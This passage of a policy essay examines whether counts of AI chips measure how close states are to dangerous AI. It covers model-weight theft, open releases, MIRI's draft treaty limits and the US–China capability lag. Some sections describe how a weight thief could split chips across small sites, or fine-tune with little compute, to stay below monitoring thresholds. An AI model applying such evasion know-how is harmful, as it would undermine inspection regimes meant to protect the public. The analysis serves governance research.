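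Chips also have the practical advantage that inspectors can find them. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for copies of a model's weights.

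### The argument that weights undo the measure

Most of these arguments concern actors that want to lead in AI or use it across an economy. An actor that wants to break into one hospital network or get help with one biological weapon may need only one working copy, in which case it makes no difference whether it can run 125 copies or 6,250.

A chip count also can't identify such an actor, because many universities and small companies have sixteen H100s for ordinary reasons. A limit low enough to include the dangerous actor would include all of them too, and a count of chip owners would miss an actor that rents its chips by the hour.

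Supporters of chip counts can argue that one copy often isn't enough, because a model that usually fails has to try many times. For some attacks, the extra attempts cost little. Kimi K3 would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of completing the simulated network attack, and these would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's cost per attempt. The argument is stronger for problems that take very long reasoning, or for an attacker who has to succeed before the defenders notice.

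USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, extends the argument to large-scale use. It says that open models reduce the computing power a company needs to run AI, so Chinese manufacturers can use AI and collect valuable industrial data from it while depending less and less on advanced chips. This is plausible for a small model that checks parts on an assembly line, but less so for research agents, because 100,000 of them could need 6,250 to 60,000 chips, depending on how much the agents read.

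Once an actor can get the weights, chip stocks measure very little about harms that take only one copy of the model. They are still the best single figure for leadership and mass use. Cases in between, such as a hacking campaign against thousands of companies, are the hardest. The small thief's 125 copies could each handle many conversations at once, which is enough for a serious campaign, but the large thief could attack many more targets before anyone reacted.

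### Controlling chips and weights together

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that power will depend both on how capable AI systems are and on how many chips they can run on. To keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, the paper proposes compute security, which means knowing where high-end chips are and stopping smugglers, and information security, which means protecting the weights. It also calls for developers to build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

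In the four-state example, compute security would slow the builder and information security would stop the two thieves. Neither would stop the downloader, who depends only on a developer's decision to publish. Hendrycks and colleagues say that open-weight models increase the risk from malicious actors. In information security, they class patching known flaws as a well-defined technical task, but not dealing with insiders, with employees who leak out of conviction, or with security that makes researchers less productive.

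An earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), combined the same two measures. It suggested that the United States might manage without an international agreement, at least in the short term, if it had strong export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights. Domestic rules would then cover all frontier development. The security is needed because export controls alone would not stop a thief from taking a trained model's weights abroad.

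Scher and Thiergart also consider how inspectors could monitor inference, which requires knowing about every running copy of a model. They think one promising way is to keep the weights inside a particular data centre and watch it closely. If a copy gets out, inspectors would have to watch every place with enough hardware to run it.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies mainly on counting and monitoring chips, and it also restricts research. Scher and colleagues set several limits on computation.

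| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Above 10^22 FLOP, but within the limits below | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The limit is stricter for existing models because weights are already in circulation. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but think governments can prevent large modifications.

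The limits would not cover some small modifications. The earlier example of fine-tuning on 58 billion tokens came to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would need approval. But Muennighoff and colleagues' fine-tuning on 1,000 answers took only around 10^19 FLOP, about a thousandth of the amount at which monitoring begins. Someone who gave a public model a narrow dangerous skill with as little compute would also fall below the limits.

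Scher and colleagues worry that, because the draft treaty leaves the world's AI chips in existence, a country that decided to break it might move too fast for others to stop. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would pass the 10^24 limit in about seven hours. The limit therefore gives almost no warning, which has to come from inspectors inside the data centre instead. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligent system would take, so seven hours is not an estimate of the time needed to train one.

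If governments instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, according to Scher and colleagues. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can still use existing models. They would gather the chips in declared facilities, which are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. This would work only if other governments were willing to act quickly against a violator.

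Scher and colleagues say that the halt has to come before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If a model could already cause a catastrophe through inference, or do much of AI research by itself, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive. The draft works as long as no weights with the dangerous capability exist, because anyone who wants that capability then has to train a model.

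That condition still appears to hold for superintelligence, the draft's actual concern, but it is doubtful for hacking. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and says that China is expected to have an equally good one within months. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models. If a halt came after such a release, anyone with the hardware to run the model could still use it for hacking.

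That hardware could be legal under the draft, which allows sixteen H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, enough to hold the trillion-weight model from the earlier example. The allowance limits memory as well as speed, and Kimi K3 would exceed the memory limit. But the limit doesn't count ordinary computer memory, which someone could use to run Kimi K3 slowly.

The small thief would break the rules by spreading its 2,000 chips over 125 buildings, because the draft forbids splitting a cluster to avoid monitoring. But each building would hold only sixteen chips, far below the size that Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find easily. The AI copies could work without a fast connection between them, since agents can coordinate by exchanging short texts.

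The allowance makes more sense as a limit on training, which is what Scher and colleagues designed it for. With less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed assumed earlier, sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, ten weeks to reach 10^23 and two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues mention that governments might lower the limit to eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-weight model would then fit only if each weight took about half a byte, as in some recent models.

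### The United States and China as a test

Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated that the US had roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models scored about as well as American ones had six and a half months earlier. Since the US led by only about half a year despite this advantage, chip stocks seem to be a poor predictor of how far one country's models lag behind another's.

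That conclusion is too quick, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computation as the last, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's computing power, both know the same methods, and both put the same share of their chips into their best model. If the effective computation behind frontier models grows by a factor G each year, the follower's lag in years is

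$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

Epoch AI estimates that each year the computation used for frontier models grows about fivefold and better methods make each operation about three times as effective, so G is about 15.

| Ratio of computing power | Predicted lag |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7 months |
| 16 | 12 months |
| 50 | 17 months |

For the sixteenfold ratio, this rough calculation gives a lag close to the 13 months that researchers would expect from computing power alone, according to 80,000 Hours. The real lag is about half that, so something besides computing power seems to help China.

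However, the size of this puzzle depends on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, and estimates of it differ widely. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 15% and the share of all countries besides China and the United States at 10%, which leaves the United States with five times China's share. At that ratio, the predicted lag is seven months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. If the fivefold ratio is right, the difference in chips alone could explain the whole lag.

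Figures for chip production point the other way. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank. They put American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, which is 43 to 111 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. But these figures cover one year's production rather than the total stock of chips, and China gets most of its computing power from other sources.

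Much of that power is hard to count. According to 80,000 Hours, the largest channel is renting chips abroad. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take its weights back to China. A count of chips inside China would have missed those servers.

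Even chips inside the country can go uncounted for years. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes how Huawei used a proxy company to get about 3 million chip dies, the silicon at the core of a chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Together, these dies could provide about as much computing power as 1 million H100s.

If the ratio is nearer 16, the most popular explanation for China's short lag is distillation. 80,000 Hours reports that IFP estimated distillation closes about half the gap and helps as much as quadrupling China's chips would. The two estimates are consistent, since the formula predicts a lag of about six months when the ratio falls from 16 to four. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly thinks that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly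 depends on copying American AI*.

ChinaTalk also expects the gap to double, from six or seven months to 13 or 14, but only if China lost every advantage of being a follower. Those advantages include distillation, methods that American companies have already shown to work, lower prices for the same training tasks, published research, and espionage, which could extend to stealing weights. If the others matter at all, distillation alone must explain less than the half that IFP attributes to it.

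Chinese researchers have also found ways to do more with fewer chips. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 about designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that greatly reduce the computation and memory a model needs for long texts. According to Hindustan Times, more than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, though this includes many who work in the United States.

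National totals are also a poor guide to how many chips any one company can use to train a model. American companies compete with each other for chips and use many of them to serve customers. 80,000 Hours notes that ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users. The gap between the best American and Chinese training runs could therefore be much smaller than the gap between the two countries' chip stocks.

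The measured lag also depends on the task. In July 2026 Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had until then taken comfort in estimates that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind. Four months later Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months. The US government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

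Under the formula, a company that loses half its computing power falls about three months further behind. If the gap grew from six months to nine, that would fit the formula, but it wouldn't show how much of China's progress depends on chips. American developers were cutting off distillation during the same months, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

On this evidence, chip stocks predict which country leads, and by how much to within perhaps half a year. Because both countries train their own frontier models, the comparison mostly tests the training term of the formula and provides little evidence about the small thief.

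### What else to track

An assessment of how close an actor is to a dangerous capability would need several kinds of information besides its chip stock.

| What to track | What it helps to estimate | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, including rented ones abroad | Training time and possible scale | Chip makers, cloud companies, intelligence services |
| Security of everyone who holds the weights | Chance of theft or a leak | Mostly the holders themselves |
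| Developers' release policies | Wait for an open model | Anyone, once developers announce them |
| Access to hosted models and weights | Chance to distill a model or take over a copy | Developers, cloud companies, host governments |
| Inference capacity | Number of copies and their speed | Owners of the hardware, inspectors |

To assess the risk of theft, an analyst needs to know the security level of every company that holds a copy of the weights, including customers. Governments could learn a good deal from answers to the questions that Banks and Grassley sent to American developers, especially if they put the same questions to everyone who hosts a copy.

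A developer's release policy can suddenly change an estimate of AI latency. A state with 2,000 chips may be years from training a model with some capability, but if a developer announces that it will publish the weights of such a model next month, the state is a month from having one. After publication, the estimated time to obtain the weights should be almost zero for everyone.

Access matters because a state can distill a model that its companies can query, and may be able to take over encrypted weights in one of its data centres. A state that relies on a model running abroad loses the capability if the developer or the developer's government withdraws access.

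Inference capacity should be counted separately, because H100-equivalents understate how well chips like the H20 run a trained model. The count should also include hardware that wasn't made for data centres, since 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work in 2026.

The chance of theft can't go into the formula as a single date. Suppose the small state hasn't yet stolen anything and has a 20% chance each year of getting a suitable model that way. Training would take it about 3.7 years if it waited for better methods, and the chance that it steals a copy before then is

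$$1 - 0.8^{3.7} \approx 0.56$$

Reporting only the 3.7 years would leave out an outcome that is more likely than not. The 20% is invented, and the public record of thefts is too sparse to estimate a real figure from. A more honest report would give a range of dates for the first working copy alongside the assumed chance of theft, and state separately how many copies the actor could then run.
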